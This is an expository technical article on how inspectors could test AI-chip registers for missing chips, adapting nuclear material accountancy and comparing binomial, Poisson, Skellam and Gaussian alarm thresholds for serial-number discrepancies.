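# Testing for Missing AI Chips When Items Are Counted One by One

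## How nuclear accountancy tests for missing material, and why chips differ

Nuclear material accountancy means recording how much uranium, plutonium or thorium a site should hold, measuring how much it does hold, and deciding whether the difference matters. Plant operators and national authorities do this work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies civil nuclear activity under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, check it independently. AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, may need similar accounts, since some draft agreements for limiting AI would set up a register of chips. An inspector who compares a register with the racks of a data centre will sometimes find a few chips missing. Someone may have taken them, or a technician may have thrown out a dead board without recording it. The inspector needs a rule for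 deciding when a shortfall is too large to attribute to ordinary causes.

For decades, nuclear inspectors have had a rule for deciding whether material is missing. It works because they know roughly how large their measurement errors are. Chips are counted one by one and need almost no measuring. This is mostly an advantage, but it removes the known measurement error that the nuclear rule depends on.

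### The material balance

The accounts of a nuclear site run from one stocktaking to the next. At the second stocktaking the operator closes the balance:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

Here $P_B$ is the inventory at the beginning of the period, $X$ is everything added since, $Y$ is everything removed, and $P_E$ is the physical inventory that the operator finds at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be on site. MUF stands for material unaccounted for, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as book inventory minus physical inventory.

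Suppose a small plant begins the year with 40 kg of uranium in powder form, receives 25 kg and ships 30 kg, so its book inventory is 35 kg. At the end of the year the staff weigh and analyse everything and find 34.8 kg, so MUF is 0.2 kg. If they had found 35.1 kg, MUF would have been −0.1 kg, an apparent gain.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats a positive MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, meaning removal to a forbidden use. A positive MUF does not show that anyone stole anything. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) derives from conservation of mass that the true balance is zero if the plant has recorded every movement. The measured balance can differ from zero because powder is a bulk material that nobody can count, so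 each of the four terms in the equation comes from instruments.

### How measurement errors become sigma-MUF

Staff measure the uranium in a drum by weighing the drum, taking a sample of the powder and sending the sample to a laboratory for analysis. Each step introduces error. Random errors vary between measurements and tend to cancel over many drums. Repetition does not reduce systematic errors, such as those from a scale that reads slightly high for every drum, but they largely cancel in the balance if the same scale weighs the material on its way in and out. Statisticians combine all these errors into one standard deviation for the whole balance, giving more weight to measurements that cover more material. This standard deviation, called sigma-MUF, is the typical size of the MUF that measurement error alone would produce.

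When operators estimate how much material could contribute to material unaccounted for (MUF), they leave out some of the items on site. Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide from the fuel maker Westinghouse, gives the example of a finished fuel rod that appears in the opening inventory and leaves with the same recorded grams. The MUF equation adds the rod's value once and subtracts it once, so any error in it cancels. When Coleman included such rods and similar items in a test calculation, the estimate of the material that could contribute to MUF came out about 150 percent too high.

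Sigma-MUF can be large in absolute terms. The IAEA's glossary lists the relative uncertainties it expects in closing a balance: 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for separate waste storage. These values go back to operating experience in the 1970s. Burr, Hamada and colleagues discuss a reprocessing plant with a throughput of about 50 kg of plutonium a day. That is 1,500 kg over a 30-day balance period, so an uncertainty of 1 percent is 15 kg.

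To test for missing material, an inspector has to know both the typical size of the error and how often an error two or three times that size occurs by chance. Nuclear accountancy relies on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for this. Burr, Bonner and colleagues give the usual reason in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*: a balance combines many measurements, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many separate errors, none of which dominates, is close to Gaussian whatever the distributions of the individual errors. The approximation is poor for a site whose balance depends on only a few measurements.

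### The alarm at two or three sigma

Assuming a Gaussian centred on zero, the inspector divides MUF by sigma-MUF and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit, which in practice is between 2 and 3. If sigma-MUF at the small plant is 0.08 kg, its MUF of 0.2 kg is 2.5 sigma, which would raise an alarm with a limit of 2 but not with a limit of 3. Coleman describes a fuel plant where staff do nothing further below two sigma, open an investigation between two and three, and carry out a formal analysis of the causes above three.

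Two probabilities describe how good such a test is. The false alarm probability is the chance that the test signals a loss when nobody diverted anything. If the measured quantity is Gaussian, setting the alarm threshold two sigma above its no-loss mean gives a false alarm probability of 2.3 percent, and setting it at three sigma gives 0.13 percent. These figures count only apparent losses, and they double if the inspector also investigates apparent gains. The detection probability is the chance that the test signals a loss when someone did divert a stated amount. It depends on that amount, since a test that reliably detects the loss of 1 kg may rarely detect the loss of 50 g.

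Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real losses. If someone takes 0.3 kg from the small plant, an alarm set at two sigma has a 96 percent chance of detecting the loss, and one set at three sigma has a 77 percent chance. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false alarm probability, and for its highest common level of sampling checks the agency aims for a detection probability of 90 percent. A test can meet both figures only if the loss is at least about 3.6 sigma. That is 0.29 kg at the small plant and 54 kg at the reprocessing plant with a sigma-MUF of 15 kg. A thief at the reprocessing plant could take much less than that each month with little risk from any single month's test. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The diverter removes material, leaves the loss visible in the accounts, and relies on a large sigma-MUF to make it look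 like ordinary error.

In nuclear accountancy, measurement error hides small thefts, but inspectors can also use it to estimate how large a discrepancy to expect when nothing has been stolen.

### Material held as items

Sigma-MUF has no allowance for mistakes. If a clerk writes 53 kg for a drum that weighed 35 kg, the 18 kg difference does not count as measurement error. In the statistical volume of its safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) defines an error as the gap between the measured value and the true value, and a mistake as any gap between the reported value and the measured one. Inference from the accounts assumes that they contain no mistakes. According to Coleman, this is useful because human error, unmeasured losses and theft are more likely to push MUF past limits that reflect only measurement uncertainty. Coleman adds that at US plants, where one balance often covers a whole site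 for a whole year, a MUF beyond the regulatory threshold is more likely to come from an accounting failure, such as leaving out a type of material, than from theft.

Inspectors can check some nuclear material without the sigma. Reactor fuel arrives as sealed assemblies, each with its own identity, and stays sealed while on site. The IAEA calls a site where all material stays in this form an item facility, and most reactors and fuel stores qualify. Inspectors there count the items, check their identities and confirm that nobody has tampered with them. According to the glossary's entry on MUF, the MUF should be zero where a site holds items, and any other value indicates a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. At a site that handles bulk material, the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF because of measurement uncertainty and the nature of the process.

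AI chips, like fuel assemblies, can be counted as individual items. NVIDIA, the leading designer of these chips, puts a visible label with a serial number and a bar code on each of its graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip), and software can usually read the number too (NVIDIA, 2023). According to the documentation for nvidia-smi, the company's monitoring tool, the serial number is globally unique and unchangeable. However, it belongs to the board, and several GPUs on one board may share it. Each GPU also has a unique software identifier, but this appears on no physical label. An inspector therefore has to settle early whether the register lists boards or chips. The IAEA's rule for items then seems to apply unchanged, and the test for missing chips would be to subtract one count from the other and investigate any difference.

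The problem is that a large data centre may hold 100,000 chips, whereas a power reactor's core holds a few hundred fuel assemblies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each item's record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. A store with 200 fuel assemblies would then have no wrong records 98 percent of the time, and investigating every discrepancy would take little work. A site with 100,000 chips would have ten wrong records on average, and only about one inspection in 22,000 would find none. Each discrepancy would still have a cause worth finding, but the rule cannot serve as a significance test at this size, because almost every inspection would find discrepancies whether or not chips had been diverted.

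Chips also differ from the fuel rod in Coleman's example, which cancels out of the balance because nobody measures it again. A chip that has sat in the same rack all year still needs reading at every stocktaking, so a mistake can occur with any chip on site each time, however well the books record it.

### Three distributions for counts and sums

Mistakes and dead chips come in whole numbers, and two distributions describe counts of this sort. The binomial distribution applies to a fixed number of items, $n$, each of which has the same probability $p$ of a given outcome, such as a misread label, independently of the others. The probability of exactly $k$ such outcomes is

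$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. Independence is the assumption to worry about. If a clerk books a whole pallet of chips to the wrong building, hundreds of records go wrong together, and the binomial formula will badly understate how often that many errors occur.

The Poisson distribution describes the number of events in a period when events happen independently at a constant average rate. It needs only the expected number, $\lambda$:

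$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. When $n$ is large and $p$ is small, the Poisson with $\lambda = np$ is almost the same as the binomial, and it doesn't require knowing $n$ and $p$ separately. Safeguards researchers already use it for count data. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) uses it to test whether a reactor is present from the few particles that a detector registers, with targets of 5 percent for false alarms and 90 percent for detection. The false-alarm and detection probabilities from the kilogram test carry over to counts unchanged.

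A Gaussian distribution describes a quantity that can take any value above or below its mean, with a standard deviation that need not depend on the mean. This suits MUF, where the mean is zero and sigma comes from separate studies of the instruments. It suits small counts less well. If each of 1,000 chips has a 0.2 percent chance of a misread label, the expected number of misreads is 2. The binomial and Poisson distributions both give a 13.5 percent chance of no misreads. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives about an 8 percent chance of a negative number of misreads.

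### What is left to test

Even if chips can be counted almost exactly, the register and the inspector may disagree about some chips when none have been diverted. The number of these innocent discrepancies is one candidate for the random quantity that remains. They include misread serials, chips counted twice, wrong entries, and failed chips removed without an entry. Unlike measurement errors in a nuclear balance, they need not centre on zero, because every unrecorded removal looks like a loss. A test would have to check whether the shortfall is larger than the number of innocent discrepancies such a site normally produces, so someone must know that number.

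Another random quantity that could be tested is the number of chips that fail or are scrapped in a year. The balance cannot reveal a false scrap record. A chip that the operator properly records as scrapped is a decrease, part of $Y$ in the equation, so the balance is still zero whether the chip went to a shredder or to an undeclared data centre. Nuclear accountancy has the same problem with what the IAEA calls MUF tuners, which are discards, transfers to waste and corrections that, if nobody verifies them, allow a diverter to set MUF to any value. A chip operator who reports far more failures or scrapped chips than usual would have to explain the excess.

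The inspector needs a rate for each quantity before choosing a threshold. Nuclear inspectors can look up the expected uncertainty for each type of plant. Nobody appears to have published equivalent figures for chips, or a statistical test for a chip balance, so the rates have to come from records of hardware failure, experiments on reading labels, and audits of other things that people count one by one.

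## How each kind of error shows up when serial numbers are matched

An inspector who only counts the chips at a site has one number to compare with the books. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a low-tech check that could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras. An inspector who also reads the serial numbers can compare the book list, which holds the serials that should be present according to the records, with the physical list, which holds the serials read on site. A serial that appears only on the book list is missing, and one that appears only on the physical list is unlisted. If there are $M$ missing and $U$ unlisted serials, and neither list contains repeats, the book count exceeds the physical count by $M - U$.

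That net difference can be zero while both lists are long. Suppose the books show 1,000 chips and inspectors find 1,000, but 40 of the recorded serials are missing and 40 unrecorded ones are on site. A count would find nothing wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance page *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* warns that even a zero inventory difference is not evidence that no theft occurred. The warning concerns measured material, where errors can offset a loss, but an extra chip can likewise offset a missing one when items are counted.

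Both lists can contain mistakes. The book list depends on people reporting events. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposed registry that requires reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction. Someone can get any of those reports wrong or forget to file it.

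The US government does not yet have a good book list for exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, want inspectors to compare the serial numbers at a data centre with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls. But they note that the licence applications and export filings BIS already holds cover cumulative shipments, not current inventories. A book list built from these filings would make every chip the owner has since legitimately moved or scrapped look like a loss. One class of approved data centres must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this requirement to others.

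### One error at a time

Assume for now that every chip sits on its own board and has one serial number. If a technician throws out a dead board without recording it, its serial stays on the book list but inspectors cannot find the board. This gives one missing serial, no unlisted serials and a net shortage of one. A stolen board produces the same result, so this error is the hardest to tell from diversion. An inspector who walks past a board without reading its serial also creates one missing serial, but a second visit to the rack corrects this.

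A misread serial usually creates two discrepancies. If an inspector reads a 3 as an 8, the true serial appears as missing and the wrong one as unlisted, so the net count doesn't change. The exception is a wrong reading that matches another chip on the book list, and how likely that is depends on how the manufacturer assigns serials. If a site's 100,000 boards had consecutive serials covering every combination of the last five digits, misreading any one of those digits would always produce the serial of another board at the site. The true serial would then be missing with no unlisted serial to pair with it, and the other board's serial would appear twice on the physical list.

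In a plain count, scanning the same board twice adds one to the total, which can hide a missing board. Matching by serial number prevents this because both scans give the same serial. Software that deletes repeats without recording them would lose useful evidence, however. Two readings of one serial at the same rack position are probably a double scan, while two readings at different positions suggest a misread or a copied label.

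A duplicate book entry adds one to the book count, so a plain count shows a shortage. Matching serial numbers removes that shortage if the two entries are identical. If a clerk mistyped the serial number in the second entry, the books list a chip that never existed, and it will appear to be missing at every inspection until someone finds the mistake.

An error in recording a transfer affects every serial number in the shipment. If 64 boards have left but nobody has recorded the shipment, the sending site has 64 missing serials. If they have arrived but the receiving site has not entered them, it has 64 unlisted serials. The IAEA manual of 1982 points out that transfers between facilities cancel out in the balance for a whole state, but only if all the facilities take stock at nearly the same time. Serial numbers make this timing somewhat less important, because an inspector can look for one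 site's missing serials among another's unlisted ones. Inspectors can also use them to detect what a count alone would miss, an operator moving the same chips from one site to the next between inspections so that they are counted twice.

Repairs are less well understood. Data centres routinely replace failed boards. Avellar and Grunewald cite a rate of about 0.45 percent a year from one research centre, and at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would exchange about 450 a year. If staff record both the board that leaves and the one that arrives, there is no discrepancy. If they record neither, and the returning board has a new number, one serial will be missing and one unlisted. If they record only the arrival, the old serial will be missing, but there will be no unlisted one. There does not seem to be public information on whether manufacturers usually keep a board's old number when they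 repair it.

A thief can produce the same pair by taking a chip and leaving a different one in its place. If the thief also copies or moves the label, the swap appears on neither list. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged a scheme of this kind by three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers at a warehouse and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies' boxes, after the real servers had gone to China (Fortune, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering and check that equipment works. They also suggest a stronger test, cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it.

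The effect of each event, shown in the table, follows from the definitions of the two lists. The net count is the number of book entries minus the number of readings, including repeats.

| Event | Missing serials | Unlisted serials | Net count | Simplest model for its frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded scrapping | 1 | 0 | +1 | Binomial over removals |
| Chip present but not read | 1 | 0 | +1 | Binomial over chips on site |
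| Misread serial | 1 | 1 | 0 | Binomial over readings |
| Misread that matches another listed chip | 1 | 0 | 0 | Binomial over readings, at a lower rate |
| Chip scanned twice | 0 | 0 | −1 | Binomial over chips on site |
| Chip scanned twice, misread once | 0 | 1 | −1 | Binomial over repeat readings |
| Duplicate book entry | 0 | 0 | +1 | Binomial over entries |
| Duplicate book entry, mistyped | 1 | 0 | +1 | Binomial over entries, at a lower rate |
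| Outgoing batch of $b$ chips posted late | $b$ | 0 | +$b$ | Poisson number of batches |
| Incoming batch of $b$ chips posted late | 0 | $b$ | −$b$ | Poisson number of batches |
| Unrecorded exchange for a board with a new number | 1 | 1 | 0 | Binomial over exchanges |
| Theft | 1 | 0 | +1 | None, since it is deliberate |
| Theft, with another chip left in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Theft, with a replica under the same label | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

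If $D_B$ is the number of repeated book entries and $D_P$ the number of repeated readings, the whole table reduces to

$$\text{net count} = M - U + D_B - D_P$$

Consider a hypothetical site with 1,000 chips on its books. During the year, staff scrap four chips and exchange eight for boards with new serial numbers, without recording either change. They also receive two chips that they have not yet entered in the books. The inspectors then misread five serial numbers and scan two chips twice. There are 998 chips on site but 1,000 readings, so the total matches the books. Matching serial numbers gives 17 missing (four scrapped, eight exchanged and five misread) and 15 unlisted (eight exchanged, five misread and two newly arrived). Only four of the 17 missing serial numbers reflect a reduction in the number of chips.

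### What counts as one item

A server contains boards, each board carries one or more packages, and each package is a sealed component with one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each level may have its own identifier. If a site has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and each GPU contains two dies, the correct total is 1,000, 8,000 or 16,000, depending on whether servers, GPUs or dies are counted.

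Mixing units within one inspection is more dangerous than a discrepancy by a factor of eight, which is unlikely to be mistaken for theft. Where several GPUs share one board's serial number, an inspector who collects serials by software, one GPU at a time, would see the same serial several times and might delete the repeats as double scans. If the register counts GPUs but the inspector has in effect counted boards, the site appears to be missing chips that are all there.

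The choice of unit also affects what a thief can remove unnoticed. If the register lists only servers, a server's serial number will still match after someone removes three of its eight boards. Registering each board would reveal the loss, but it requires about eight times as many readings, each of which can go wrong. It probably makes sense to register the smallest part that someone could remove and use elsewhere, which for most AI hardware is the board or module.

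An agreement may set its limit in a unit other than the number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists total computation, processing speed and a measure called total processing performance as possible units, and states that the agreement must still specify which types of chip to track. Such limits work well with serial matching, because inspectors can look up the type of each missing chip to find how much computing power is missing. A thief who swaps a new chip for an old one leaves the number of chips unchanged, but the computing power on site falls.

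Koopmanschap and Barten also describe tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. The natural unit changes from die to package to board, so such a register needs records that link their identifiers. An error in a link can make a chip appear missing even if every label on site is correct.

The most durable identifier is stored in the die itself. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes this industry-standard number, called the electronic chip ID (ECID). It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer (the disc of silicon from which the factory cuts the dies) and the die's coordinates on that wafer. The factory writes it by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon while testing the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. An attacker with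 electrical access could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses but could not set it to a chosen value without rebuilding the circuit.

Reading test pins is slower than scanning labels, so inspectors would probably use it only on a sample or on serial numbers they cannot explain. It could resolve some cases that labels cannot. A repaired board with a new label would still have its old die, an exchanged board would have a different one, and an empty replica would have none.

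It is less certain how complete the manufacturers' records are. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced logic chips, has "in all likelihood" kept the identifiers of every AI chip it produced, according to nacicankaya. This is an inference from how chip factories work, and the post cites no confirmation from TSMC. The post proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which would make any later alteration detectable without revealing any individual chip. The fingerprint would not show where the chips went or correct an entry that was wrong when TSMC recorded it.

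### How the IAEA treats mistakes

Nuclear inspectors face mistakes of this kind too. Sigma-MUF covers only measurement error, so it doesn't show how large a discrepancy these mistakes could cause. The IAEA's manual calls them "quite difficult if not impossible to model properly" and suggests two partial remedies. Inspectors can assign a tolerable range to each source of trouble and combine the ranges, or they can judge a plant against the past record of plants with acceptable control. The manual warns that both methods are hard to apply objectively.

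The manual gives a procedure for mistakes that inspectors find. Inspectors divide the plant's material into groups of similar items, check a sample of the records in each group, and note the size of each mistake. They assume that the sizes of unintentional mistakes in a group are spread evenly over some range, estimate that range from the mistakes found, and scale up to the items they did not check. The sum over all groups, $Z$, estimates the net effect of the remaining mistakes on MUF.

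In the manual's worked example, inspectors find 16 mistakes at a uranium fuel plant. The estimate of $Z$ is −212 kg of uranium, plus or minus 368 kg (two standard deviations). According to the manual, there is no reason to believe that the mistakes have a net effect, since that interval includes zero. The standard deviation of $Z$ is 184 kg, a little below the plant's sigma-MUF of 212 kg. (The manual's text says it is higher, but its figures contradict this.) Mistakes thus add nearly as much uncertainty as all the instruments together. About 72 percent of the variance of $Z$ comes from a single mistake of 0.228 kg, which inspectors found in a sample of 15 records and scaled up to a group of 1,800.

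This procedure does not work for chips because it treats the number of mistakes found as fixed and takes all the uncertainty from their sizes. Every unrecorded scrapping is a mistake of exactly one chip. If inspectors found several of them and nothing else, the manual's formula would give a variance of zero, although the number of mistakes could easily have been different. That number is the main thing to model for chips, and the manual has a separate method for it. When inspectors check 48 of 360 items and find none wrong, for example, that method puts the 95 percent upper limit at 21 wrong items.

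In one respect, chips are easier to account for than powder. Nearly every mistake with a serial number has one of the few effects in the table, whereas a clerk can misstate the weight of a drum by any amount.

### Models for the number of errors

Most of the errors fit a binomial model, since each has a known number of opportunities to occur and a small chance of occurring at each one. If a site removes 450 boards in a year and each removal has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of going unrecorded, the expected number of unrecorded removals is 9. A Poisson distribution with mean 9 is a close approximation, and it is exact if the number of removals is itself Poisson and each one goes unrecorded independently of the others. Misreads follow the same model, with the number of readings in place of the number of removals and a misread rate that has to come from experiments.

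Errors will sometimes not be independent. A new technician who doesn't know the procedure may leave every removal unrecorded for a month, and a badly printed batch of labels may cause dozens of misreads. The error count is then overdispersed, meaning it varies more than a binomial or Poisson model with a fixed rate predicts.

Late transfers are an extreme case. Suppose the number of unposted outgoing shipments at an inspection is Poisson with mean 0.5, and each shipment contains 64 boards. The expected number of missing serials is then 32. The standard deviation is 45, compared with 5.7 for a Poisson count with the same mean, because 61 percent of inspections find no unposted shipment and the rest find at least 64 missing serials. It is therefore better to model the shipments and search for their paperwork than to treat the boards as separate events.

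### The net of shortages and surpluses

Leave aside batches for a moment, and let $S$ be the number of errors that create only a missing serial and $A$ the number that create only an unlisted one. If both are Poisson and independent, with means $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_A$, the net difference $S - A$ follows the Skellam distribution. *Modelling handball outcomes using univariate and bivariate approaches* (2024) credits J. O. Irwin with the case of equal means in 1937 and J. G. Skellam with the general case in 1946. To find the probability of a net difference of $k$, add up all the ways of reaching it:

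$$P(S - A = k) = \sum_{j} P(S = j + k)\,P(A = j)$$

where $j$ runs over all values for which neither count is negative. The mean is $\lambda_S - \lambda_A$ and the variance is $\lambda_S + \lambda_A$. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, but the difference cannot be, since, as *Fluctuations of conserved charges in relativistic heavy ion collisions* (2015) points out, it can be negative.

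When inspections average 6 shortages and 4 surpluses, the net difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The difference is zero in about 11 percent of inspections, even though almost every inspection has some errors.

Real counts are only approximately Poisson, but this matters little when errors are rare and independent. *Approximation of the difference of two Poisson-like counts with Skellam* (2017) develops a mathematical method for justifying the approximation in such cases. The approximation would be poor if boards went missing 64 at a time, because those losses would not be independent.

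Misreads break the model in a different way, because their two entries arise together. Let $W$ be the number of events that create a pair, which may be misreads or unrecorded exchanges. The lengths of the two lists are then

$$M = S + W, \qquad U = A + W$$

and they are not independent. When one list is long because of many misreads, so is the other. In the difference, $W$ cancels and $S - A$ is left, which is still Skellam with the original means. The handball paper gives the same algebra for two scores with a shared component. *Bayesian models for prediction of the set-difference in volleyball* (2019) traces the correlated case to work by Karlis and Ntzoufras in 2006. The cancellation works whatever the distribution of $W$, so even a batch of bad labels does not disturb the net difference, provided that each misread produces a full pair.

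It is a mistake to treat the lengths of the two lists as independent Poisson counts and put their means into the Skellam formula. Suppose the example also had an average of 50 misreads, which add to both lists, so that the lists averaged 56 missing and 54 unlisted serials. The formula would then give the net difference a standard deviation of 10.5, but the true value would still be 3.2. A theft of 15 chips would raise the expected net difference by 4.7 true standard deviations but only 1.4 of the inflated ones, so an inspector using the wrong figure would probably miss it.

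Adding the two lists together has the opposite problem. The total, $S + A + 2W$, averages 110 entries. Its standard deviation would be 10.5 under a Poisson model, but it is actually 14.5 because each misread adds two entries. A total of 131 would look like a two-sigma excess under the Poisson model when it is only 1.4 sigma, so a test based on that model would raise too many false alarms.

If the thief replaces each of the 15 stolen chips with another chip, the theft adds 15 pairs to $W$ but does not change the net difference, $S - A$. Inspectors can find such pairs through reconciliation, which means re-reading items and checking records to explain the discrepancies. Re-reading should remove most of the 50 misreads, since the correct serial is still on the board, but the 15 substitutions and any unrecorded exchanges would remain. If a site made 450 exchanges a year, all for boards with new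 numbers, and recorded none of them, the 15 substitutions would be hidden among 450 pairs from legitimate exchanges that look the same.

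## Binomial, Poisson and Gaussian alarm thresholds compared

Inspectors who have re-read the labels and searched the paperwork may still have some missing serials that they cannot explain. Testing whether there are too many of them requires an error rate, and for now assume that the inspectors know it exactly. Each of the $N$ chips on the books has the same probability $p$ of becoming an unresolved missing serial without any theft, and the chips are independent of one another. (Real rates are uncertain and chips may share them, so real counts will vary more.)

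The two examples here are invented, and both involve a site with 100,000 chips. In the first, $p$ is 0.00002, so an honest site has two unresolved missing serials per inspection on average. In the second, inspectors count the chips that the operator reports as failed in a year. They expect 3,000 because $p$ is 0.03, and the same arithmetic applies to both cases. The thresholds and detection probabilities for chips below are illustrative calculations.

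Nuclear inspectors also score items this way. In what the IAEA manual calls an attributes inspection, each item conventionally scores 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is not. Under the assumptions above, the total score follows a binomial distribution.

### The exact test

Let $X$ be the number of missing serials that ordinary errors produce. The chance of seeing at least $c$ of them is

$$P(X \ge c) = \sum_{k=c}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

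The inspector chooses a false alarm probability, $\alpha$, and sets the alarm threshold at the smallest $c$ for which $P(X \ge c)$ is no greater than $\alpha$. With a Poisson distribution of mean $\lambda = Np$, the same chance is

$$P(X \ge c) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the chance of five or more missing serials is 5.3 percent, of six or more 1.7 percent, and of seven or more 0.45 percent. If the false alarm probability is limited to 1 percent, the inspector therefore raises an alarm only at seven or more unexplained missing serials.

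The alarm threshold has to be based on the chance of at least $c$ failures, not exactly $c$. At a large site with 3,000 expected failures, even the most likely count has a probability of only about 0.7 percent, so a rule based on the chance of exactly $c$ would treat every result as rare.

The test flags only high counts because theft adds missing serials. A very low count can also indicate a problem, but detecting it requires a separate test on the lower tail. If a site normally has 30 discrepancies before reconciliation and its staff suddenly report none, the Poisson probability of that result is about 1 in 10 trillion, and a likely explanation is that someone copied the book list instead of reading the labels.

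### How far the Poisson is from the binomial

Statisticians usually measure the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions, considering every possible event, such as "at least seven missing" or "an even number missing". If the distance is 0.01, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most one percentage point.

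Le Cam (1960), in *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution*, proved that if $N$ independent events have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the distance between the distribution of the number that occur and a Poisson distribution with the same mean is at most $\sum p_i^2$. (The original formula has an extra factor of 2 because its measure of distance is twice as large.) When all the probabilities equal $p$, the bound is $Np^2$.

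The bound is excellent for rare errors and useless for common ones at a large site, because it grows with the number of chips. In 1984 Barbour and Hall found a sharper result, which Sason (2013), in *Improved Lower Bounds on the Total Variation Distance for the Poisson Approximation*, sets beside Le Cam's:

$$\frac{1}{32}\min\!\left(1,\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\sum p_i^2 \;\le\; d_{TV} \;\le\; \frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}\sum p_i^2$$

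With equal probabilities the right-hand side is $(1-e^{-\lambda})\,p$, which is less than $p$ however many chips the site has. It can't be tightened by more than a factor of 32, because the lower bound is always at least 1/32 of it.

| | $p = 0.00002$ | $p = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count among 100,000 chips | 2 | 3,000 |
| Le Cam's upper bound | 0.00004 | 90 |
| Barbour and Hall's upper bound | 0.000017 | 0.03 |
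| Barbour and Hall's lower bound | 0.0000006 | 0.0009 |
| Actual distance, approximately | 0.0000045 | 0.007 |

A bound of 90 is useless to the inspector, since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. Le Cam also proved a bound that does not grow with $N$. On the scale used here, it is 4.5 times the largest individual probability, or 0.135 in the second case. Le Cam remarked that its constants were certainly much too large.

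The Poisson approximation is accurate enough for missing serials with $p = 0.00002$. Barbour and Hall's bound limits the error in any probability to about 0.002 percentage points, which is small even compared with the Gaussian three-sigma false alarm probability of 0.135 percent. The bound gives much less assurance for failures with $p = 0.03$, because it allows an error of up to three percentage points, about 22 times the 0.135 percent that the inspector is trying to control.

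Molenaar, in *How to poison Poisson (when approximating binomial tails)*, objects to such measures because the largest absolute errors usually occur near the middle of the distribution, whereas hypothesis tests use the tails. Molenaar therefore calculated the relative error in the tails and found that the ordinary Poisson approximation overstates both tails unless $p$ is very small. With 40 trials and $p = 0.1$, for instance, the chance of eight or more events is 4.2 percent, but the Poisson gives 5.1 percent. An inspector using the Poisson at the 5 percent level would miss a result that the exact test counts as significant. A 1952 textbook rule allowed the Poisson whenever $p$ was below 0.1, but Molenaar found relative errors of 9 and 17 percent even at $p = 0.05$.

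The Poisson error makes false alarms less likely, and it is small for the chip example. With 3,000 expected failures and a false alarm probability of 0.135 percent, the exact binomial threshold is 3,164 and the Poisson threshold is 3,167. Using the Poisson threshold would mean that an alarm needs three more failures, and it would reduce the true false alarm probability to 0.11 percent.

Molenaar proposed an adjusted Poisson mean that gives much more accurate tail probabilities, which was valuable when people looked them up in printed tables. Software now sums the binomial directly, so an inspector who knows both $N$ and $p$ needs no approximation. The Poisson is still the natural choice when past inspections have established only the expected number of errors.

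### Chips with different error probabilities

So far every chip has had the same $p$. In a real data centre an old board may be more likely to fail than a new one, and a label near a hot exhaust may be harder to read. It might seem that this variety would make the total less predictable. If the chips are still independent and the inspector knows the average probability $\bar p$, it does the opposite:

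$$\text{variance} = \sum p_i(1-p_i) = N\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The last term is never negative, so differences in failure probability between chips can only reduce the variance. For example, if 3,000 particular chips were certain to fail and the other 97,000 were certain to survive, the average probability would still be 3 percent, but the total would be exactly 3,000 every year and the variance would be zero.

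Realistic differences between chips change the variance only slightly. If half the chips have a 1 percent chance of failing and half have a 5 percent chance, the variance falls from 2,910 to 2,870 and the standard deviation from 53.9 to 53.6. If the average $p$ is 0.00002, and half the chips have twice that and the rest have zero, the variance changes by less than 0.0001.

A smaller variance does not guarantee fewer false alarms, because variance only loosely constrains the far tail. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) proves the stronger result that, for a fixed mean, the chance of a count inside any range that includes the mean is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. *Approximating the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Choi and Xia, 2002) combines Hoeffding's work with a later result to show that, for any count at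 least one above the mean, the true upper tail probability is no larger than the binomial one, and the binomial one is smaller than the Poisson one.

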